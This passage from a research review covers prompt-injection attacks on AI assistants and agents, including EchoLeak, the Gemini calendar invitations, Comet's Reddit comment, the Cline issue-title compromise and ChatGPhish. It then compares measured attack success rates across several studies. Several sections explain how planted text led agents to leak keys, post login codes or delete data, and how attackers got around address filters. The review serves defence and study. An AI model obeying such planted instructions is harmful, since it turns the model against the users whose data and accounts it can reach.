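EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and files it had just retrieved. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in production. "Weaponized" is too strong, because only the researchers are known to have used the attack. It also had a close predecessor, a February 2024 attack described in *Trust No AI* (2024), in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The victim had to click that link, and EchoLeak's main advance was that it required no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

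Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Outsiders can't check this, but Microsoft was well placed to know because both the emails and the outgoing requests passed through its services.

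Copilot has had other flaws since, including a critical one that let an unauthorised attacker obtain data, which Microsoft disclosed in the advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 2026). Microsoft had fixed the flaw by then and knew of no exploitation. It does not explain how an attack would start, so the advisory is weak evidence that email in particular remained a problem.

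A related attack, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that an employer monitoring its own computers might see no trace of the request, because it came from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's browser. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

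### A document uploaded for a summary

In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT "connectors", which let it search a user's accounts on services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that used a document containing tiny white text. The attacker had to get the document to someone who used connectors and guess what kind of secret that person might keep. Zenity's researchers chose API keys, the passwords programs use to access a service, and stored some in a test Google Drive account.

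The user uploaded the document and asked for a summary. The hidden text claimed that the request was a mistake and told a story about a developer who needed the keys before a deadline. ChatGPT searched the Drive, found the keys and put them in an image address. As with EchoLeak, displaying the answer would send the keys out.

The first attempt failed because OpenAI's software checks an image's address before displaying it and rejected the attacker's server. The researchers then moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft service for storing files, which the check accepted. Anyone can rent space there and log incoming requests, including the data attached to each address, and the keys appeared in that log.

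In Zenity Labs' demonstration, the victim uploads the file and asks about it. Many people do this every day, but an attacker still has to wait for a particular person to do it. An insider could improve the odds by planting the same text in every document they can edit. The Decoder's news article *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* made the attack sound even easier than it was, reporting that sharing a document with someone was enough and that the victim did not have to do anything.

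Zenity Labs gives no date for a fix and describes OpenAI's address check as insufficient. The demonstration is therefore good evidence about ChatGPT in 2025, but it doesn't show whether the same route still works.

### A calendar invitation that waits for "thanks"

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, mostly by putting instructions in the titles of calendar events. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. A setting controls whether the calendar shows invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the victim replies. Stricter settings give less protection against a colleague or former partner, whom the calendar may already treat as known.

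In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator plans the work and calls separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and the phone's apps. These agents cannot call one another, but the orchestrator reads their output and can call all of them. When the victim asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent retrieved an event title containing a planted instruction and passed it to the orchestrator. The instruction was to act only after the user's next polite reply, and the victim later typed something like "thanks". The delay got around one of Google's safeguards.

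Gemini then opened windows and turned on a boiler in the researchers' own homes, and deleted calendar events in their accounts. On Android phones, it also joined a Zoom meeting that streamed the victim's video and opened a web page whose server could estimate the victim's location. An attack that combined two invitations sent out the titles of six meetings in a web address.

The paper counts 14 attack scenarios as demonstrated, which is slightly generous. For disinformation stored in Gemini's long-term memory, Nassi and colleagues rely on an earlier demonstration by someone else, and they describe a self-spreading email worm only as something an attacker could build. They rate ten of the 14 as high risk or worse, and nearly all as "very likely". That rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack:

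(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

The scores cover equipment, expertise, timing, knowledge of the target, preparation and what the victim has to do. A score of 2.4 or higher counts as very likely. None of the six factors measures how often an attack succeeds, so "very likely" here means easy to attempt. Brodt and colleagues, who analysed the Zoom attack, note that asking about the calendar was not guaranteed to activate the instruction.

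The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement of 26 June, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injections. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that their proposed mitigations, which overlap with Google's, would lower the likelihood score to about 1.2, or "unlikely". They assume that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of work. They did not test this, and there is some reason to doubt it, because the EchoLeak attack got past a classifier with a reworded email. Confirmations are probably harder to evade, because they don't depend on recognising the attack.

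### A Reddit comment read by an AI browser

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can open pages and fill in forms using the accounts its user is logged in to. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that a Reddit comment could make the assistant use this access against the user. Chaikin and Sahib describe the test in *Agentic Browser Security*.

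The attacker posted a comment with the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. They didn't have to know who would read it. The user opened the discussion and pressed the button for a summary. Comet's assistant then did the following without further input:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address.
2. It began a new login with that address, so that Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
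3. It read the code in the user's Gmail.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

With both, the attacker could take over the Perplexity account. A real attacker would have to see the reply before the code expired, and the user would have to be logged in to Gmail and, presumably, Reddit. But the attacker would not need their own server, because Reddit carried both the instruction and the stolen data.

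Browsers normally prevent one website from reading a user's data on another, but this doesn't help here because the assistant visits each site as the user. Chaikin and Sahib also found that Comet passed page text to the model without separating it from the user's request.

Perplexity's attempts to fix the flaw show that a vulnerability can remain after it appears to be patched. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July and Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but a retest on 28 July found it incomplete. On 13 August the attack appeared to be blocked, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further tests showed that Perplexity had not fully prevented this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. In a later article, which Willison quotes in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Brave describes more flaws in Comet and other AI browsers and calls the problem "systemic". Brave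 benefits from criticizing a competitor, but it was building a similar assistant itself, and Perplexity acknowledged the original flaw.

### A GitHub issue that probably led to a real attack

The best-documented repository case of 2026 concerns Cline, an AI coding tool with about five million installs. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or request) on an open-source project. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent running Claude to read and respond to each new issue. Adnan Khan describes in *Clinejection* (2026) how an attacker could use an issue's title to steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

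The attacker needed a GitHub account and could read the agent's public setup. No Cline user or employee had to do anything, because the agent ran automatically on every issue. In Khan's test, the issue title described a tool error and presented installing a software package as the fix. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, and the model had no chance to read that script.

The agent had no access to the publishing credentials, but an attacker could reach them through the project's cache on GitHub. A project's automated jobs can share this store of files so they don't have to download the same ones every time. The agent's job could write to the cache, and the job that published Cline's nightly test version read from it. An attacker could therefore force out the genuine files, put altered ones in their place and wait for the nightly job to run them. That job held the credentials,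 which also worked for publishing the main version of Cline.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository with his own API key, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers succeeded against the same model about once in 200 attempts. Khan does not give his number of attempts and may have refined the wording first, but Cline's setup probably explains much of the difference. Its software inserted the title into the agent's request, where it had the authority of a user's message, and the injection asked the agent to fix a tool error, which looks like part of its job. A low average attack success rate is therefore little protection if the application presents a stranger's text as its own instructions.

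Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline's developers merged a fix about half an hour later, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction of the events. They removed the agent and stopped using the cache in publishing jobs. They also told Khan they had replaced all the credentials, but they had deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line tool.

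On 17 February someone used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of that tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computers of people who downloaded it. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right credential. The main program file was unchanged, so the damage seems to have been limited to unwanted software, though someone with the same access could have distributed something much worse.

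This attack probably began with an issue title. In late January, an account named glthub-actions, easily mistaken for one of GitHub's own, opened and closed a series of test issues, finishing by 31 January. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that matches Khan's public tool for tampering with caches. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan considers the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the attacker used it. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, he says he never ran overt tests on Cline's own repository.

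Other coding agents had similar weaknesses. In April 2026 Aonan Guan and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University described attacks on tools from three companies (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). When Guan typed an instruction into the title of a proposed code change, Anthropic's security-review tool posted its own API key as a public comment. Like the Comet attack, this required no outside server (OODA Loop, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*).

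### A web page that turns a summary into a phishing message

An outside author can also use the assistant to deceive its own user. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security firm Permiso in May 2026, describes a page whose text sets a format for summaries. When the user chose "summarize page" in Firefox, ChatGPT gave a correct summary, then added a warning that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to the attacker's site. The attack worked from a GitHub project page and from an ordinary website that the researchers had built. The flaw was in how ChatGPT displayed the answer, not in Firefox.

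The page's author did not have to know anything about the reader, and the assistant did not need access to private files. The warning gained credibility from appearing in the assistant's answer. Andi Ahmeti, the researcher who found the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that ChatGPT's website displayed links and images from the summarised page as live elements of its own answer. In another version, the answer contained a QR code. A user who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, where any link checks in the desktop browser do not apply.

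Loading an image also gave the attacker the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time of the summary. The image addresses in Permiso's examples were fixed in advance, so they could not carry anything from the conversation, unlike those in Zenity's attack. The more serious outcome, a stolen password, would require the user to believe the warning and act on it. Permiso did not test how many people would do so.

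OpenAI's response was inconclusive. Permiso submitted its report on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a revised report with more detail on 1 May. OpenAI first marked it "not applicable" and later marked it a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that OpenAI already knew of the issue.

CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that The Register reproduced the attack on 29 May, the day Permiso published it. The reproduction makes the finding more reliable than a single firm's screenshots would. There was no sign of a fix when eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) appeared two days later. VPN Central's *ChatGPhish Attack Turns Web Pages Into Phishing Payloads Inside ChatGPT Summaries* reports that OpenAI pointed to its Lockdown Mode, which gives users a more restrictive option but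 does not fix the default mode.

### Private data, outside text and a way out

In a post about EchoLeak, Willison (2025) attributes such thefts to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": one system has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. Each is an ordinary feature of a useful assistant. The table applies his three conditions to the six main cases.

| Case | Private data within reach | Outside text | Way out | Last known status |
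|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Company email, files and chats | Email | Image address, relayed by Teams | Fixed May 2025 |
| Zenity's document | Google Drive | Uploaded file | Image address on Azure | No fix date given |
| Calendar invitation | Meetings, email subjects, camera | Event title | Web address or Zoom call | Mitigations in place by June 2025 |
| Comet | Perplexity account and Gmail | Reddit comment | Reply on Reddit | Fix still incomplete after 20 August 2025 |
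| Cline | Publishing credentials, through the cache | Issue title | Commands with internet access | Agent removed 9 February 2026, credential revoked 17 February |
| ChatGPhish | None needed | Web page | Link, QR code or image | No confirmed fix at the end of May 2026 |

The pattern fits theft better than other harms, because an assistant that meets only some of the three conditions can still do damage. Opening a window or deleting a meeting requires only outside text and the power to act, and ChatGPhish relies on the user to hand over the private data.

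Removing any one of the three should be enough to prevent theft, and the vendors' existing safeguards mostly focused on stopping data from leaving. Microsoft and OpenAI both restricted which addresses an answer could load, but a single approved service that passes data on can defeat such a restriction, and researchers found one in both cases. Reddit and GitHub are even harder to exclude, because an agent that works there has legitimate reasons to post.

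Keeping outside text away from the model makes the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages, and point out that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. Limiting what the assistant can access or do often reduces its usefulness less. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs access to its user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion, and Khan recommends preventing an agent that sorts bug reports from running arbitrary commands.

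A vendor can't judge the danger from one agent's permissions alone. Cline's agent had restricted GitHub permissions and no publishing credentials, but an attacker could still reach those credentials through a cache the agent shared with another job.

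## Controlled experiments on how often assistants obey planted text

Researchers measure how often planted text works by repeating attacks under fixed conditions and counting the successes. Published rates range from a fraction of a percent to 100%, and much of that variation arises because researchers counted different things as a trial.

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest rates. They built a city guide, posted comments on it as an attacker would, and asked four web agents to summarise or analyse the page. They worded the planted instructions as advice on the user's task, such as a note that the page was out of date and a better version was elsewhere. One agent joined the attackers' video call with the user's camera on, because it had read in a comment that this would improve the summary.

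The success rates of 80% to 100% apply to only one of the four agents, Browser Use. Shapira and colleagues ran it with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each pairing of attack and model. Stalling the agent or sending it to another site worked 90% to 100% of the time, and stealing a file or posting on social media worked 80% to 100%. With 20 trials, an observed 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The researchers also had to reword some of the harder attacks, so the rates measure how reliably a finished attack repeats rather than how often a first draft succeeds.

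OpenAI's Operator was harder to attack, though no rates were reported for it. It usually asked for confirmation before posting, but it posted an embarrassing comment when the user had said they were going for coffee and wanted the whole task handled. These agents and models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Dziemian and colleagues collected far more trials through a three-week contest, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents that used software tools (18 scenarios), wrote code (15) or operated a screen (8). In one scenario, a user asks the agent about urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. The attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

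Participants could try as many texts as they liked, see each response, and submit the attempts they wanted judged. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's answer revealed the attack. Participants submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 passed, which is 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts. The published rates are percentages of all attempts.

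These rates understate how often the agents carried out the harmful action, because an attack usually counted as failed if the agent revealed it to its user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published figures imply about 2%, compared with an official rate of 0.5%.

Dziemian and colleagues later selected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them on all the models. (Models that cannot read images got a slightly smaller set.)

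| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of the selected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Selecting attacks that had already worked raised the rate five- or sixfold on each of these models, partly because the set includes attacks that had beaten the same model before. Those attacks did not work every time, but on the Claude and GPT models they beat the same model again in at least half of the reruns.

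The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of those collected against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. An author who does not know which assistant will read a text would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant model available, though this takes many more attempts.

An attacker's technique seems to matter less than which model is attacked. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was inserting fake reasoning that the model might take for its own, which worked 4.3% of the time. Asking the model to stop thinking critically worked 4.1% of the time, and offering rewards or threatening punishment worked 4.0% of the time. These rates are only slightly above the 3.2% average, whereas the success rate against the weakest model was 17 times the rate against the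 strongest. The comparison somewhat understates the differences between strategies, because a typical attempt combined four of them.

One participant found a more general template, which presents the conversation as a simulation and the planted instructions as its control panel. With small changes, it succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a test of difficult science questions tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but quite different attack success rates. Within the Claude family, the larger models had lower rates, with 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more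 than general ability.

Attacks succeeded more often on agents using tools (4.8%) than on agents operating a screen (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%). The coding scenarios drew on real transcripts, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training.

### Figures from the developers

AI developers run their own tests for this weakness and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Gray Swan, the firm that ran the competition, also supplies a benchmark that Anthropic uses. On the external benchmark discussed earlier, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

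A model that does well on one benchmark may not improve as much on other tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. But on safety tests for coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Digital Applied (2026) quotes coding results from the same card. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses, succeeded 0.41% of the time against the new model and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. It is unclear from the summary whether these are percentages of attempts or of scenarios. They are probably percentages of attempts, since 0.41% of scenarios would require more than 240 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use test of Opus 5 had 14. These figures are second-hand, from a marketing company's blog, so they deserve less weight than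 the benchmark results.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, is less favourable about the June card. It objects that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that the card's headline makes the results sound better than they are. It also reports similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The two accounts of Mythos 5 may both be right, since it could have scored above Opus 4.8 but below Mythos Preview.

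None of these figures is for Anthropic's newest model. The November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has its own section on prompt injection in agents.

Comparing companies is harder because they report different things. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but no separate success rates for each kind of agent or for repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without absolute success rates. Both companies have since released newer models and may now report more. Dziemian and colleagues provide an outside figure for Gemini 3 Pro, which they included when they reran their selected attacks. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

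### An automated attacker

People wrote the attacks in the competition one at a time. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, automated the work, using a group of language models to find a place for planted text, write it and improve it. They tested the system in a sandbox with working copies of a code-hosting site, a discussion forum, a classified-ads site and a tool for managing a database. A run has several stages:

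1. The target agent does an ordinary task, such as replying to open issues in a code project, while MUZZLE records what the agent reads and does.
2. MUZZLE ranks the places on those pages where an outsider could write, and puts a placeholder in the best one.
3. The agent repeats the task, which shows where the placeholder appears in the model's context.
4. MUZZLE tries out planted instructions at that point in the context until one seems to divert the model.
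5. The agent does the whole task again with the planted instruction in place. If the attack fails, MUZZLE works out whether the wording or the location was at fault and tries again.

Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks that worked from start to finish. This figure is the total number of successful runs in their tables, out of 100, with five runs for each combination of agent, model and goal. A representative successful run took about 15 minutes.

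| Agent and model | Where the agent was working | Runs | Agent adopted the attacker's goal | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | Code site, forum or classified ads | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| Browser Use with GPT-4.1 | Forum | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Browser Use with Qwen3-VL-32B | Forum | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent-E with GPT-4o | Code site | 15 | 9 | 7 |

GPT-4o often accepted the attacker's goal but then abandoned it, especially when the next step was to delete something. GPT-4.1 and Qwen completed every attack they began. Agent-E completed seven of its 15 attacks on the code site, whereas Browser Use with the same model completed three. Syros and colleagues attribute this to Agent-E's design, in which a planning model delegates each step to a second model that controls the browser. The planning model receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect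 that the second model is doing something else.

Some of the attacks would be hard for a user to foresee. An agent browsing classified ads read a planted reply that directed it to the database tool, and in two of five runs it logged in and deleted a table of orders. On the forum, GPT-4o hesitated when the attacker used planted text to ask directly for the user's password. But when the attacker presented a fake login page as a verification step needed for the task, the agent entered the password in four of five runs.

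Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE with fixed templates from an earlier benchmark, WASP. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.7%) and the templates in six (20%). This comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. The 44% in the table is a better estimate of how often MUZZLE finds a working attack, but it comes from a search with several tries, so it is not the chance that a single planted text will work.

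The targets were also fairly easy to attack. The three models are well behind today's best, and neither agent had a dedicated defence against injection. To study an agent, MUZZLE has to run a copy of it and read the traffic between that copy and its model, which anyone can do with an open-source agent. The attacker also has to know roughly what the user will ask.

### False claims that change a decision

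In these experiments, the attacker mostly wants something the user never asked for. Zhang and colleagues instead tested attackers who only want to change the result of the user's task, like the buyer described earlier who tries to inflate a refund. They built 90 cases in three simulated workplaces. In 28 cases, a supplier, partner or client shares material with a company's internal assistant. In 31, an outside contributor tries to influence a bot that helps maintain an open-source project. In the other 31, a buyer or seller gives evidence to an agent that settles marketplace disputes.

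The user's request always specifies how to settle the matter, either directly or by naming a record or procedure the agent can check, so the agent can reject a false claim. For each case, the researchers wrote several planted texts that gave different reasons for the same wrong outcome. They ran 1,433 of these attacks on each of five models, first with no defence and then with various defences. One defence was a filter that looks for injected instructions in tool results and removes them before the agent reads the results.

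| What the planted text does | Example from the refund case | Success, no defence | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the outcome directly | Refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Misstates a rule | Policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Misstates the consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Misstates the options | The system cannot process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
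| Misinterprets a figure | The $899.99 shown leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Misstates a fact | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Combines several of these | | 21.8% | 14.0% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. A direct request, which most other experiments test, worked less often than a false rule, option or fact. The agents still completed the user's task in 83.7% of the attacked runs, compared with 95.3% without an attack, so a user may receive finished work with one wrong number in it.

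Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also in the competition, where attacks on it succeeded only 1.0% of the time. Several differences may explain the gap. The competition counted all of the participants' failed experiments, and it usually required the agent to hide the attack. Its harmful actions were also clearly against the user's interests, whereas a refund agent is supposed to issue refunds, and only the amount is wrong. This last difference is the most worrying because it would also apply outside the laboratory.

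The models' behaviour gives this some support. Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted the planted text in 44% of the runs the researchers examined. When it resisted a direct request, it called the text manipulative 69% of the time, but it did so much less often when it resisted false facts or misinterpreted figures. So even when the model reached the right decision, it often treated the false claim as an ordinary error.

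The cases may understate the danger, since few real users tell an assistant which record outranks which. But the researchers also paired every planted text with a task that depended on it, which overstates the danger because a real buyer cannot be sure that an agent will ever make the relevant decision.

### Influence without instructions

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that false, biased or selectively incomplete information can steer an agent even if it ignores every planted command. In one example, a website sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest flight should take this offer if the promise is true. If the promise is false, the agent has spent its user's money on a scam while following the user's instructions.

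A filter that looks for instructions will not catch such a page, because the page contains none. Training a model to treat web content as data does not help either, because the agent is already using the refund promise as data. An honest seller could publish the same sentence, so even a very good filter cannot tell honest sellers from dishonest ones by the text alone. The agent needs information from elsewhere, such as complaints from earlier customers.

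This also limits the benefit of making agents more suspicious. An agent that ignored all persuasive information would be useless for shopping or research, since people want it to change its mind when it finds a better offer.

This approach already appears to be in use. Schlichtkrull cites fake marketplace listings, reported in early 2025, in which sellers warned human readers not to buy, leaving automated buyers to fall for them.

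To measure the weakness, he wrote 60 scenarios with the help of a language model, ten each on charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. In each one, an agent finds a misleading document while researching something for a user and must decide whether to include it in a summary. He tested 19 models. Claude Sonnet 4 included the fewest documents (61.7%), and two of Cohere's models and a small Google model included the most (98.3%). The models included fake charities almost every time, while the average for finance and health was between 70% and 75%.

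He then repeated the test with extra information. Averaged over the 19 models, the results were:

| What the model received with the document | Share of misleading documents included |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% |
| A sentence refuting the document | 39% |
| A critical description of the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

A warning about the source worked better than a refutation of the claim. This helps defenders because one background check on a website can cover everything it publishes. But Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings himself, so they were always available and correct. By his account, the best automated fact-checkers get only 60% to 65% of real claims right, and they would struggle particularly with a charity set up the day after a disaster.

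The 88% is also less alarming than it looks. The published rates cover only misleading documents, and a model might include nearly any relevant document when asked this question. Without a rate for honest documents, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to gullibility. Including a document in a summary is much less serious than sending money to the charity it describes. The experiment shows quite convincingly that models seldom reject a plausible document without outside help, but not how often such a document leads to harm.

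### Is this one problem or two?

Schlichtkrull treats influence without instructions as separate from prompt injection because it contains no command. Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection by whether the source has authority over the decision, not by whether the text gives an order. The second row below is therefore an attack by content for Schlichtkrull and a prompt injection for Zhang and colleagues.

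| Planted text | Contains a command? | Right source for the matter? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page tells an agent to send it a file | Yes | No | The wording, or a check on the action |
| A buyer misstates the platform's minimum refund | No | No | The platform's own records |
| A ticket seller makes a false promise about its refunds | No | Yes | Evidence from elsewhere |

An attacker can use commands and false claims almost interchangeably. In the refund cases and others like them, direct requests and false claims led to the same wrong outcomes at broadly similar rates. An attacker can also easily reword one as the other. Shapira and colleagues noticed that Operator was less likely to raise an alarm when they phrased a planted instruction as a recommendation.

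The difference matters more for defenders, because the filter in Zhang and colleagues' experiment completely removed 78% to 85% of the direct requests but only 26% to 34% of the false facts and misinterpreted figures. The direct requests were still among the easiest to catch after the researchers rewrote all the attacks to avoid detection, so careful wording does not seem to explain the gap.

This evidence suggests there are two problems, and authority is the better way to separate them. A company can write down who decides the size of a refund, and software can then reject a figure from anyone else. No such rule can establish whether a seller will keep a promise. An agent has to look for evidence and weigh it, and like people, it will sometimes be wrong.

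The division works only when somebody has settled who decides what. Zhang and colleagues designed their cases to be clear, but two reviewers still agreed only 85% of the time on whether the user's request settled the decision against the attacker. An open question such as which laptop to buy has no official source. A manufacturer is the right source for a laptop's weight, but not for whether it is the best laptop, and a product page usually mixes both kinds of claim.

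### Why laboratory rates differ from rates for text found online

When Khodayari and colleagues gave models real instructions from the public web in plain text, the models followed 3.9% of them. That is slightly above the 3.2% average in the competition, where people were trying hard to win money. It is far below the 80% or more in *Mind the Web* and in MUZZLE's comparison with fixed templates, so a laboratory setting does not produce high rates by itself.

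Selection probably explains most of the difference. The highest rates are for texts that researchers had already refined or seen succeed. In the competition, selecting successful attacks raised the rate at least fivefold on the same models. Most people who plant text on the web never learn whether it worked, so they can't make this selection.

Attackers in experiments also get many more tries. The competition's participants made an average of 585 attempts each. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but together the participants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) used for the main results. A company that reads about such an experiment may therefore be reassured or worried, depending on which figure it sees.

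Knowing the task also gives an attacker an advantage. Participants could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and MUZZLE built each attack around something the user had asked for. The most common planted instruction on the web asks for random numbers. It has to work on any visitor and suits hardly any task. But the detection phrases that ICML's organisers hid in papers suited the task of writing a review, and in tests most models usually included them.

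Differences between models can raise or lower the rates. The selected competition attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on one model and 53% on another. MUZZLE's high rates come from models without dedicated protection. However, the trial with real web instructions included several small models, which obeyed most often, so its low rate is probably not due to stronger models. Success was also easier to achieve in that trial, which counted changes to a summary, while the competition required a harmful action.

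All of these experiments, including the trial with real web instructions, put the planted text where the model would read it, so guaranteed retrieval does not explain the gap between their rates. It does mean that every rate here is higher than the share of planted texts that would succeed on the open web. Even in MUZZLE's sandbox, other posts soon buried the new forum posts it published and the agent never saw them, so MUZZLE had to reply to posts the agent was already going to read.

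Some outside authors have most of the advantages that researchers have in the laboratory. A supplier who invoices a company every month knows that the company's assistant will read the next invoice, knows roughly what the assistant will decide, and can see from the payment whether a false claim worked. For that supplier, the 11% to 23% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured without a defence is probably a better guide than the 3.9% rate for instructions left on web pages.

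## How users unknowingly carry planted instructions into assistants

Most content authors, unlike regular suppliers, cannot count on an assistant to read their text, but some can get a user to bring it to the assistant. A carrier is a user who unknowingly brings a planted instruction to an assistant by clicking, pasting, uploading or forwarding.

When a user pastes or attaches text that contains planted instructions, the model is almost certain to read it, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on the assistant retrieving it. Pasted text can also carry the user's authority, which attackers who write on web pages can only try to fake. For example, some of the 212 templates that Ye and colleagues tested declared that the command came from the user.

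### What the user's authority adds

Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, measured how much it matters which route a planted instruction takes to an agent. They built 728 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, an existing test environment for agents that handle office work, messages, travel and banking. In some tests, they put the attacker's instruction in a tool result, such as an email the agent opened. In others, they put it at the end of the user's own request. They also ran tests in which they removed a necessary detail from the request so that the agent had to ask for it, then put the instruction in the answer.

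| Model | Success in a tool result | Success in the answer to the agent's question | Success in the user's own request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 66.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
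| Qwen3 32B | 18.7% | 42.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 77.3% | 65.5% |

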